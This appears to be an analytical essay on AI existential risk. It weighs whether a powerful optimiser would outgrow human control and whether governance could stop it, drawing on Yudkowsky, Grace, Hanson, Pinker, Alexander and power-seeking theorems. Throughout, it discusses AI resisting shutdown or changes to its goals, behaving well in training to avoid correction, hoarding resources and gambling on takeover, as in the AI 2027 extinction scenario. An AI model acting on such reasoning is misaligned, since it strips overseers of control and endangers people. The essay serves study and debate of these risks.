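# AI as an unbounded optimiser, and whether that makes politics and governance futile

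## What the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given an influential account of how this could happen. In his account, a sufficiently capable AI pushes the world towards whatever its goal favours, and keeps gaining ability and resources until human interests no longer affect the result. Some people who accept this account conclude that laws, treaties and public pressure cannot help, and that only a technical solution can, if it is ready before the dangerous system exists.

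Critics dispute different parts of the argument that AI will be an unbounded optimiser and that this makes politics and governance futile. Some think AI won't be such an optimiser. Others accept that it will, but deny that politics is therefore futile. A further objection is that talking about AI this way may discourage people from acting at all. These positions are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary, most of which goes back to essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2004 and 2008.

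### Optimisation processes

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) defined an optimisation process as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. More loosely, it is anything that reliably steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering, whether or not it thinks. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict the individual turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived across town and took a different route.

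Chess programs behave in the same way. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Optimization* that someone playing against it could predict its victory much more easily than its moves or the final position. In billiards, by contrast, one normally has to work through every collision to know where the balls will stop after a shot.

Evolution fits the definition even though it has no mind. Natural selection keeps chance mutations that leave more copies of themselves, and over enough generations this produces a wing or an eye, which randomly shuffling the same molecules would almost never do. But Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that neither evolution nor humans have consistent preferences, so the definition fits both only approximately. It fails completely when gene variant A displaces B, B displaces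 C and C displaces A, because the population then cycles through the variants and there is no consistent ranking of them.

A company is a mixed case, since it contains people who think but often produces results that none of them planned. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such systems as optimisation on two levels. A slow outer test, which for a firm is bankruptcy, trains and constrains faster decision-making inside, and the inner process may be misguided for a long time before the outer test takes effect. Courts, tax offices and regulators also constrain companies every day, so being an optimisation process does not put something beyond the reach of politics. The pessimistic argument needs a further premise about how powerful the process is compared with the institutions around it.

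### Why Yudkowsky avoided "intelligence"

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is about what goal to give a beneficial superintelligence. In it, Yudkowsky warned readers that he still wrote "Artificial Intelligence" although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He called an AI "Friendly", with a capital F, if it had reliably beneficial motives.

He had several reasons. The word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, and so of the small differences between humans, when the range that matters runs from the amoeba to the human and possibly far beyond. It also leads them to imagine a humanlike mind and motives. In the 2006 chapter he asked readers to picture a map on which all of humanity is a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger circle for biological life, inside the huge space of possible minds, which lies within a still larger space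 of optimisation processes. Evolution is in that outermost region. Nobody can predict what it will produce by asking what they would do in its place, and biologists who tried this before the 1960s got a lot wrong.

People also disagreed about whether machines "really" think. After Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were rushing to assure everyone that the winner was not actually intelligent. Yudkowsky had once held something close to that view. In a mailing-list message of September 1999, *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, he called the program's play brute force, "an autonomic process that happened to play chess". By 2008 he thought the question was beside the point. He wrote that "you are still dead" if an AI that someone calls merely mechanical takes a series of actions that ends in the death of everyone.

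*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how writing a science-fiction story changed his mind. He had long thought of evolution and human intelligence as opposites. For the story, he invented a device that was neither, a physical effect that simply forced certain outcomes to occur. This third example helped him see that evolution and intelligence each narrow the future to a small range of possible outcomes. He still associated the word "goal" with something that has desires.

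A reader posting as Roko objected under that essay that his own mind was not an optimisation process of the kind described, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are poor examples and do not maximise expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability), but he still defended the general idea. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about definitions, but Roko's second point is harder to dismiss because it concerns facts. One can define a class of systems clearly and still not know whether the AI that companies build will belong to it.

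### Measuring optimisation power

"Powerful" needs a meaning too, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. The calculation needs an ordering of outcomes from better to worse by the lights of the process, and a measure over the possible outcomes, which for a finite set can be a simple count. Take the outcome that the process actually reached. Count all the outcomes at least as good as that one and divide by the total number. The result is a share, p, and

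optimisation power = log2(1/p), in bits.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible designs for a machine part and a process finds the best one. Then p is 1/1,024, and since 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together, the power is 10 bits. If the process finds only the 32nd best design, p is 32/1,024, or 1/32, which gives 5 bits. A design that only just makes it into the better half gives 1 bit. Each further bit halves p, so at 20 bits p is about one in a million. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits from unrelated problems can be added, so 10 bits on each of two such problems make 20 bits together.

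A preference ordering is easy to invent after the fact. After 30 coin flips, one can always claim that some hidden process wanted exactly that sequence of heads and tails. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that describing a system's preferences and capability should make its future behaviour easier to predict, by enough to justify the added complexity of the assumption. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants heads does not improve the prediction.

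The formula does not include time or effort. A reader of the earlier essay, *Optimization*, noticed that by this measure alone, the best method is usually to try everything. A program that tests all 1,024 designs and one that finds the winner after ten tests both score 10 bits. Yudkowsky kept the measure but defined intelligence separately, to account for efficiency. *SEQ RERUN Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises his definition as optimisation power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that already went into making the system. If tests are the only resource, the first program gets about 0.01 bits per test and the second gets 1. By this standard evolution is stupid, however impressive its products, because it uses millions of years and whole ecosystems to make them. Yudkowsky also required intelligence to work across many domains, so he called it "efficient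 cross-domain optimization". A program that can only play chess does badly by this definition.

This is one of many proposed definitions of intelligence. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* refers to a catalogue of 71 compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg, whose own definition, written with Marcus Hutter, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For questions of risk, how much a system can achieve probably matters more than how efficiently it uses resources, since a wasteful process with enormous resources can do as much damage as an efficient one. Another reader objected that wealth and political power also let people bring about unlikely things, and asked what distinguishes intelligence from them. This objection is a problem for a definition of intelligence but hardly matters for an account of danger, because the worry there is about a system that acquires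 all three.

The formula is of limited use. A 2014 forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, reports that a search for the term in the index of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, led only to an account in terms of other vague quantities. The post also criticises discussions of the idea for ignoring computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work a problem demands. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate the number for most real problems, and he offered it as an ideal for rougher judgements to approximate. So when someone writes that an AI's optimisation power will grow, they are nearly always using the phrase informally.

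### Goals that end and goals that do not

A high score in bits of optimisation power does not imply that a system's goal is unbounded. Deep Blue was very precise at steering a chess game towards checkmate, and its task ended when it got there.

A goal is bounded if some achievable state of affairs satisfies it completely, as with heating a room to 20 degrees or making a hundred paperclips. A goal is unbounded if more resources would always allow a better outcome, as with making as many paperclips as possible. An unbounded optimiser is a system with an unbounded goal. Mathematicians use "bounded" differently. If a system scores 1 − 1/n for making n paperclips, its score is bounded in the mathematical sense because it never reaches 1, but every extra paperclip still raises the score, so the goal is unbounded in the sense used here.

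*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contains two early examples of such goals gone wrong. In the first, an AI built to maximise the signal from a reward button, which users press when they are pleased, fills the solar system with ever-larger digital representations of its total reward. In the second, an AI trained to make humans smile covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Both examples assume that the AI has enormous power and a goal with no end.

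Neither assumption implies the other. The 2014 post cites a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, an early discussion of purpose in machines. The paper tied purpose to negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from its target and corrects itself as it approaches, as a thermostat does. The post took this as a hint that machines with "explosive" purposes might be rare or bizarre, but it is only a hint, because people can design a machine to maximise something. An endless goal does not guarantee success either, since gene pools still evolve to extinction even though natural selection has no end point.

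### Alignment and governance

The two broad places to intervene are alignment and governance. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity, intend. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes two ways this can fail. The system may not work as its makers believe, or it may work as they believe but have the wrong goal because they chose badly. Governance covers the laws, treaties, standards, company rules and public pressure that shape who builds AI and how. Good alignment research makes a given system safer to run, while good governance can determine whether anyone runs it and can require a company to do the alignment work first.

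Yudkowsky argued in the 2004 paper that, without a technical solution, it does not matter what the would-be designer of a superintelligence wants, because "those intentions will be irrelevant to the outcome". This is a strong argument against a builder who relies on good intentions. It does not apply to a government that prevents the building, since a ban does not depend on the machine doing as its makers wish. Yudkowsky treated whether a ban could work as a separate question, sorting plans into "local" ones that a single group can carry out and "majoritarian" ones that need the cooperation of most of those involved.

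### Three claims

With these terms in hand it is possible to state the dispute as three separate claims.

- **The growth claim:** a powerful misaligned optimiser would expand until it overwhelms human interests.
- **The futility claim:** if the growth claim is true, politics and governance cannot prevent the outcome.
- **The discouragement claim:** describing AI as an unstoppable optimiser makes people less likely to act politically.

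The first claim is about machines, the second about human institutions and the third about audiences. Someone who thinks the danger is so grave that states must stop anyone from building such a system accepts the growth claim as a reason for political action, and so rejects the futility claim. A campaigner who expects the real harms of AI to come from surveillance or concentrated corporate power may reject the growth claim as a fantasy, and therefore regret that it leaves people feeling helpless. Someone who thinks frightened people lobby harder can believe the first two claims and doubt the third.

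The discouragement claim also does not count against the growth claim, since a description can be both demoralising and correct. Discouragement can, however, make the futility claim truer. If enough people come to believe that politics is useless and stop taking part, governments face less pressure and do less.

Different evidence bears on each claim. The growth claim itself combines several claims. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, breaks the case for an AI catastrophe into premises that a critic can deny separately, including that alignment is difficult, that AI systems will seek power, that this will disempower humanity and that the loss would be catastrophic. Much of the support for the first two comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining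 resources. The relevant evidence here consists of arguments, mathematical theorems about optimal behaviour, and observations of existing AI systems. The arguments vary in strength. Yudkowsky, for example, described his own comparison between evolution and a self-improving AI as analogical reasoning, good at best for qualitative predictions.

The futility claim depends on what states and companies can do, so none of this can establish it. The relevant evidence includes the history of other dangerous technologies, the record of AI policy to date, and how many builders would have to cooperate for restraint to work. To test the discouragement claim, researchers would need to check the texts for claims that politics is pointless, and run experiments that measure how willing people are to act after being shown different descriptions of AI risk.

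## The argument that a powerful optimiser outgrows human control

No single text states the growth claim in a form that everyone who believes it would accept. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that critics who accuse them of endangering the world offer "no standard argument to respond to". They have a stake in the matter through their AI company, Mechanize, which first published the essay on its website, but the complaint is fair. Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, writes out a version of the argument before criticising it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Her version has three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for people, and systems with such goals could take control of the future. The version below splits the reasoning into more steps, so that a critic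 can deny one premise and keep the rest.

### The premises

1. The system has a goal, and it chooses actions that serve the goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without anyone stopping the system.
3. The system can use its capability to gain more capability.
4. The first system to pass a certain threshold decides the outcome for everyone.
5. Humans are in the way, or consist of matter that the system can use.

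If all five are true of a system whose goal conflicts with what people want, the growth claim follows.

The feared system has a goal, unlike a calculator, which can be extremely capable without steering the world toward any outcome. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could excel at all of these and never come to care about people. The thesis is only about which goals are possible, not which are likely.

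The second premise is instrumental convergence. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed this idea, arguing that an agent with a goal for the future has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can help achieve the goal if it still exists. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. An agent might make an exception, for example by adopting a new goal to win the trust of trading partners. But the reasoning applies to a wide range of goals, and Bostrom extended it to acquiring better technology and more resources.

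Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to want some resources, but not to want all of them. An AI that heats a room soon has all the electricity it can use, while one with an unbounded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can always use another power station. Even an AI with a bounded goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an AI with a fixed number of paperclips to make could keep building instruments to check that it had counted them correctly. An AI that stops once it is 99% sure of its count avoids this problem. So the argument has to assume either that the AI's goal is unbounded or that it never stops trying to become more certain it has met a bounded one.

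The third premise turns a demanding system into a growing one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Suppose an improvement of size 1 lets the system find further improvements of size k, which lead to others of size k², and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If each gain in ability leads to a further gain k times as large, and k stays below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the first. That is twice the first gain when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter compared this with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, where k was only 1.0006 and the reaction still doubled about every two minutes. But k in AI research could fall as the easy improvements run out, and Grace makes the related point that a feedback loop can be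 real but slow. Technology, for example, has helped to improve technology for centuries. An endless goal also doesn't imply endless growth, because an AI might have the goal of making unlimited paperclips but be unable to improve itself.

The fourth premise is what Yudkowsky, in the same chapter, called the first-mover effect. He assumed that the first AI past a threshold, possibly the point at which k passes 1, could wipe out humanity if it had bad motives, or protect humanity from any later hostile AI if it had good ones. Without this premise, one system could still do a lot of damage, but other AI systems, and people using them, could resist it.

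The last premise explains why such a system would not leave people alone. In Yudkowsky's best-known phrasing, the AI need not hate people to have a use for the atoms in their bodies. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI called Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around human settlements for about three months, then finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) as an example of the forecasts he rejects.

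### One project or a whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the first-mover premise with Yudkowsky in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that machine intelligence could make growth much faster. Hanson thought that the world economy, which had been doubling about every 15 years, might come to double in months or even weeks. They disagreed about where the growth would happen.

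Hanson argued from history that farming and industry each sped up growth enormously, yet neither let a single village or factory take over the world. Innovators sold their products, rivals copied them, and workers took ideas to new jobs. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that told investors it would soon dominate the economy because its software made its staff better at writing software. Few investors, he argued, would believe it. The closest real case he offered was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which invented the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to use its own tools to build better ones. The laboratory's ideas were excellent and spread throughout the computer industry, but it never got far ahead of everyone else.

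Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had sped up only part of the work. The thinking still took place in human brains, which no tool could redesign, so k stayed well below 1. An AI that rewrites its own program improves the system that makes the improvements. He also argued from evolution that modest changes in design could have enormous effects. Human brains are a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and broadly similar in structure, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft.

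They also disagreed about what makes an AI capable. Hanson thought it was mostly a large store of knowledge, which takes many people to gather, and he expected AI builders to adopt common standards so that they could share it. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into design to matter more, and thought that systems built on different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Large language models fit parts of both accounts. One general design handles translation, programming and much else, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But each model absorbs a huge stock of human writing and depends on an industry of chip makers and power suppliers, and developers copy each other's methods quickly. This looks closer to Hanson's view of who would get the growth.

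One system can overwhelm everyone else only if growth is local, meaning that the gains stay mostly within that system. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's total capability. After 20 doublings it is about a million times larger (2^20 is 1,048,576), which makes it equal to the rest of the world if the rest has stood still. But if the rest has also doubled 20 times, because the project sold its improvements or rivals copied them, the project still has only a millionth of the total, however fast it grew.

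Even if Hanson is right, people aren't necessarily safe. Grace's outline includes a slower route, in which many AI systems gradually come to hold more power and resources than humans do, without any single system winning. But this would happen through markets, contracts and laws over a longer period, so governments would have much more opportunity to intervene than in a sudden takeover.

### Weak goals and zealous ones

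In her essay, Grace thinks the term "goal-directed" covers very different things. A utility maximiser always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of value, so it has reason to control anything that might affect the score. Other systems, which Grace calls pseudo-agents, tend to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so. She places them on a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also operates the windows, to one that renovates the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

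A machine can be useful without being anywhere near that far end. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a vast number of rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. It would tidy the house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways of tidying, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. She also thinks buyers might prefer such machines. If zealous optimisers do damage whenever their goal is slightly wrong, buyers have a good reason to avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

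Commercial incentives also point the other way, because companies will pay more for a system that finishes a long project without supervision, and such a system has to find ways round obstacles. Coherence arguments describe another pressure. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. A system that detected such a cycle in its own preferences would have a reason to make them consistent, and so to become more like a maximiser. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it is strong or leads anywhere in particular, because a confused system that repairs one inconsistency may create another. Her broader complaint is that we know neither how strong these pressures are nor how strong they would have to be for the argument to succeed. That seems right, and neither side can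 settle the question by argument alone.

A related objection starts from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. This builds habits that worked in the situations the system encountered, but nothing in the procedure makes the score the system's goal. Taking over the world was never among the actions the system tried and was rewarded for. A fanatical maximiser would also waste effort and alarm its testers, so training should weaken any such tendency. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning most naturally produces something like her rule-following robot, although she said that she did not know and that the systems of the time were not the ones to worry about.

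Evolution, like AI training, works by trial and error, yet it produced people who plan decades ahead for things it never selected for. If training tasks are long and varied enough, a general ability to plan may score better than any collection of habits, and the system can then use that ability in situations that training did not cover. A system that understood its situation might even behave well during training just to stop its developers from changing its goal. But the human example only partly supports the pessimists' case. People can plan, but as Yudkowsky conceded to Roko, they do not maximise expected utility, and very few devote their whole lives to one measurable thing.

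Defenders of the argument can answer that only the most capable system needs to be a relentless optimiser. If the first system past the threshold decides everything, a thousand AI assistants with more limited aims offer no protection against it. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from typical cases, but it depends on the first-mover premise. If Hanson is right and capability spreads, the relentless optimiser would face a thousand more limited systems that are nearly as capable, along with their owners. The answer also assumes that the leading system is the relentless one. That is plausible, since planning is a large part of being capable, but developers also have the most reason to watch their best system closely.

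Grace also argues that an AI with short-term goals would have little reason to accumulate power, just as a player who wants above all to win today's timed game of chess gains nothing by saving up for lessons next year. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise assumes a goal that extends into the future. Companies will probably want AI systems that can run projects for several years but not for a century, since people seldom plan that far ahead. A pessimist can reply that a few years is enough if an AI can take over quickly, but the argument then depends more on rapid growth.

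Grace also doubts that a slightly wrong goal has to end in disaster. People's values differ, and most of us would not regard a future shaped by someone else's values as worthless. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If boredom were left out, for example, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. The best reply is that an image generator only has to produce typical faces, while a powerful optimiser searches for the outcome that scores highest on whatever it has learned. An approximation that works well in ordinary cases can fail badly at such extremes. How badly it fails depends on how strongly the system optimises, so this objection again depends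 on the difference between weak and zealous goals.

### How much intelligence is worth

Even a zealous system needs the means to win, and Grace thinks people exaggerate how much intelligence helps its owner. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is better off because of what millions of other people have worked out and passed on. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI slightly smarter than any one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society.

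However, a company that has trained one such AI can run many copies of it, and the copies can read most of what humanity has written. Grace grants that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. The outcome then depends mainly on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own ends, which the informal argument leaves out. Grace says that AI systems probably can't take over the world if all of them together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann, but probably can if they amount to a million human civilisations.

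She also gives examples of greater intelligence bringing little or no advantage. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also matter, and AI systems may have little of these, especially if their earnings go to their owners. People using AI tools that have no goals of their own might also remain nearly as capable as AI systems that do have goals.

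One reply is that these examples involve small differences in intelligence, or creatures that are not competing. Elephants and humans do compete for land, and elephants survive largely where people allow it. Grace disputes that human differences are small. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion. But they kept improving, and no human can now win a match against the best programs. The advantage a machine can gain depends on how much room a task leaves above human level, which Grace calls headroom. Noughts and crosses has none, and weather forecasting has little because small errors grow so fast. A contest may have a lot, since a player who is already very good still gains by being better than the opponent. A struggle for control is a contest, so chess is a closer comparison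 than weather forecasting, which gives the pessimists the stronger example.

Taking over the world would also take a lot of effort and resources. Grace observes that she would like some good romance in her life, but that seizing control of the universe is not a sensible way to get it. The same is true of most goals people have. This objection is strong for bounded goals but much weaker for endless ones. Suppose a takeover has a 1% chance of success and would let an AI make a million times as many paperclips, while failure would leave it with none. On average, the attempt yields 10,000 times as many paperclips as carrying on peacefully, so a pure maximiser would try it. An AI that needs only a hundred paperclips, and can already make them, would be giving up near-certain success for a 1% chance.

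### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In autumn 2026 Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, argued about whether intelligence can keep rising. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. In September he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios, including the paperclip maximiser, are preposterous.

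Pinker's first argument was that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, and finally to a machine that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge is limited because it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

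Alexander answered that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he said, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass humans. He reminded Pinker of their earlier disagreements. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in this way, but GPT-4 did not. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the September letter, relays Pinker's admission that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

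Alexander also used statistical evidence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. He cited studies that find something similar in rats and across primate species, and work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He mocked the idea that a quantity must be perfectly well defined before anyone can compare it by bringing up *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a joke paper from 2017. It "proves" that no machine can be larger than a person because things can be large in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person.

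Alexander has the better argument about whether such comparisons make sense, but the growth claim needs more from them than he shows. A common factor means that a model which does better on one test will probably do better on the next. It does not show how far the scale extends, or what a given score allows a system to do in the world. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, and rightly says that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at or just below human level. But nothing in the argument shows that the ceiling is high enough for one system to defeat everyone else. Richard Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, connects his discussions with Pinker to a further possibility, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

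Pinker's point about observation and experiment holds up better than his point about quantity. A clinical trial can't finish until patients get better or worse, however clever its designer is. If progress depends on many such experiments, k will be lower or each round of improvement will take longer. Grace similarly expects AI to make science extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and gives medicine as an exception. Some AI research may speed up more, since many of its experiments run on computers, but the largest ones take months and a great deal of hardware.

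Pinker replied at length in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and "not an elixir". Robbins also reports Pinker's claim that AI's dependence on human suppliers for chips and electricity is a safeguard against an apocalypse. By Robbins's account, Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves.

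Pinker's older complaint, that pessimists imagine an intelligent tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination", is weaker. Readers who discussed an earlier debate of his, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence. They were right, because that argument does not assume any such lust. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" for this reason. He wrote that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

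### The comparison with corporations

Grace's last objection is to the argument as a whole. She restates it with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still makes sense. Corporations pursue goals, profit is not the same as human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right aim. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from humanity, yet few people regard them as a threat to human existence. An argument that leads to this conclusion about corporations must be missing something.

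Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. She answers that proponents of the argument about AI should then say so and explain why AI is different. They can, at least in part. A company needs employees, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign, and it cannot copy its best engineer ten thousand times overnight. An AI that did all of a company's work would not have these limits. But this explanation adds the premise that the system can manage without human cooperation. The system would have to run its own data centres and power supply and eventually make its own chips, or else persuade or deceive people into doing so. Grace still thought that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

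## What theorems about optimisation show

Several researchers have tried to prove parts of this argument. Most of their theorems are about instrumental convergence, and one is about AI systems whose goals leave out something that people care about. Thorstad has criticised the power-seeking theorems in detail. He disputes how much they reveal about any AI that people might build, but not the proofs themselves.

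### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. It receives a reward that depends only on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time.

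Suppose an agent can stop now, which leads to one final outcome, or continue and choose among three others. It cares only about the final outcome. Nobody knows its goal, so each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is optimal three times in four. If continuing let it choose among 99 outcomes, continuing would be optimal 99 times in 100.

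Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the stopped state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. The state with three outcomes to choose from has power 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

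The theorem does not need random rewards. Take any four rewards, such as 10, 7, 5 and 1, and consider all 24 ways of assigning them to the four outcomes. Stopping gets the 10 in only 6 of them. This is what "most" means in the theorem: it compares the number of rearrangements that favour each choice. Turner and colleagues prove a general result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Pick any single state in which the agent could stay for ever, and suppose that it could also stay for ever in some other state. Then

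P(ending up elsewhere) ≥most P(ending up in that state),

where P is the probability that the choice is optimal. Being shut down is a state of this kind, and an agent cannot leave it to reach the others, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most rearrangements of the rewards favour staying away from the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

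The result applies only to optimal policies, in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. The route with more power is also not always the best one for most goals. In one of their small examples, it is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

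An agent could avoid shutdown without taking over, since all three outcomes open to it if it continues could be harmless to people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Taking from places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent allocates resources to regions and acts in them, and its total utility is the sum of the utility it gets from each region. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

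A "cheap lunch" is a plan that pays back all the resources it uses and yields some more, as solar panels eventually do. If an agent is indifferent to a region, taking a cheap lunch there never makes it worse off. If it can also use the proceeds to gain something elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This extends to regions that the agent cares about a little. Let c be the most it could lose in the region and G the amount it could gain elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if

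G > c.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1 in any region, which leaves a useless X and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight. Suppose the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3. Each time the agent burns a 1 in the people's region to make one in the other, it loses 1 point and gains 3, so it keeps doing this for as long as the other region has 0s to fill.

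Thorstad replies that designers would give the human region a large weight, so resources would flow towards people. But in the model, an agent that cares about the human region still doesn't leave it alone. It fills the region with as many 1s as it can and burns the rest, and people want something more complicated than a region full of 1s. This answer to Thorstad is reasonable, but it depends on the AI's values differing from human values, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

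The model includes people only as part of the state of a region, so any resistance from them has to be counted among the resources an agent uses to take that region's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people for as long as it gained more from trade than from force. So under the inequality, taking is the better option only when it uses few enough of the agent's own resources, and how many it would need to take humanity's is an empirical question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found the informal idea obvious.

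### Optimising an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when it does harm to optimise a goal that leaves out something people care about. In their model the world has L attributes, and people are better off with more of each. A robot optimises a proxy for what people want that counts only J of these attributes (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

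In a small example of the same kind, people care about x and y, and the true value of a situation is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of either therefore adds less than the one before, and losing nearly all of either is terrible. There are 10 units to divide, so x + y = 10, and the proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy score) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
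| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
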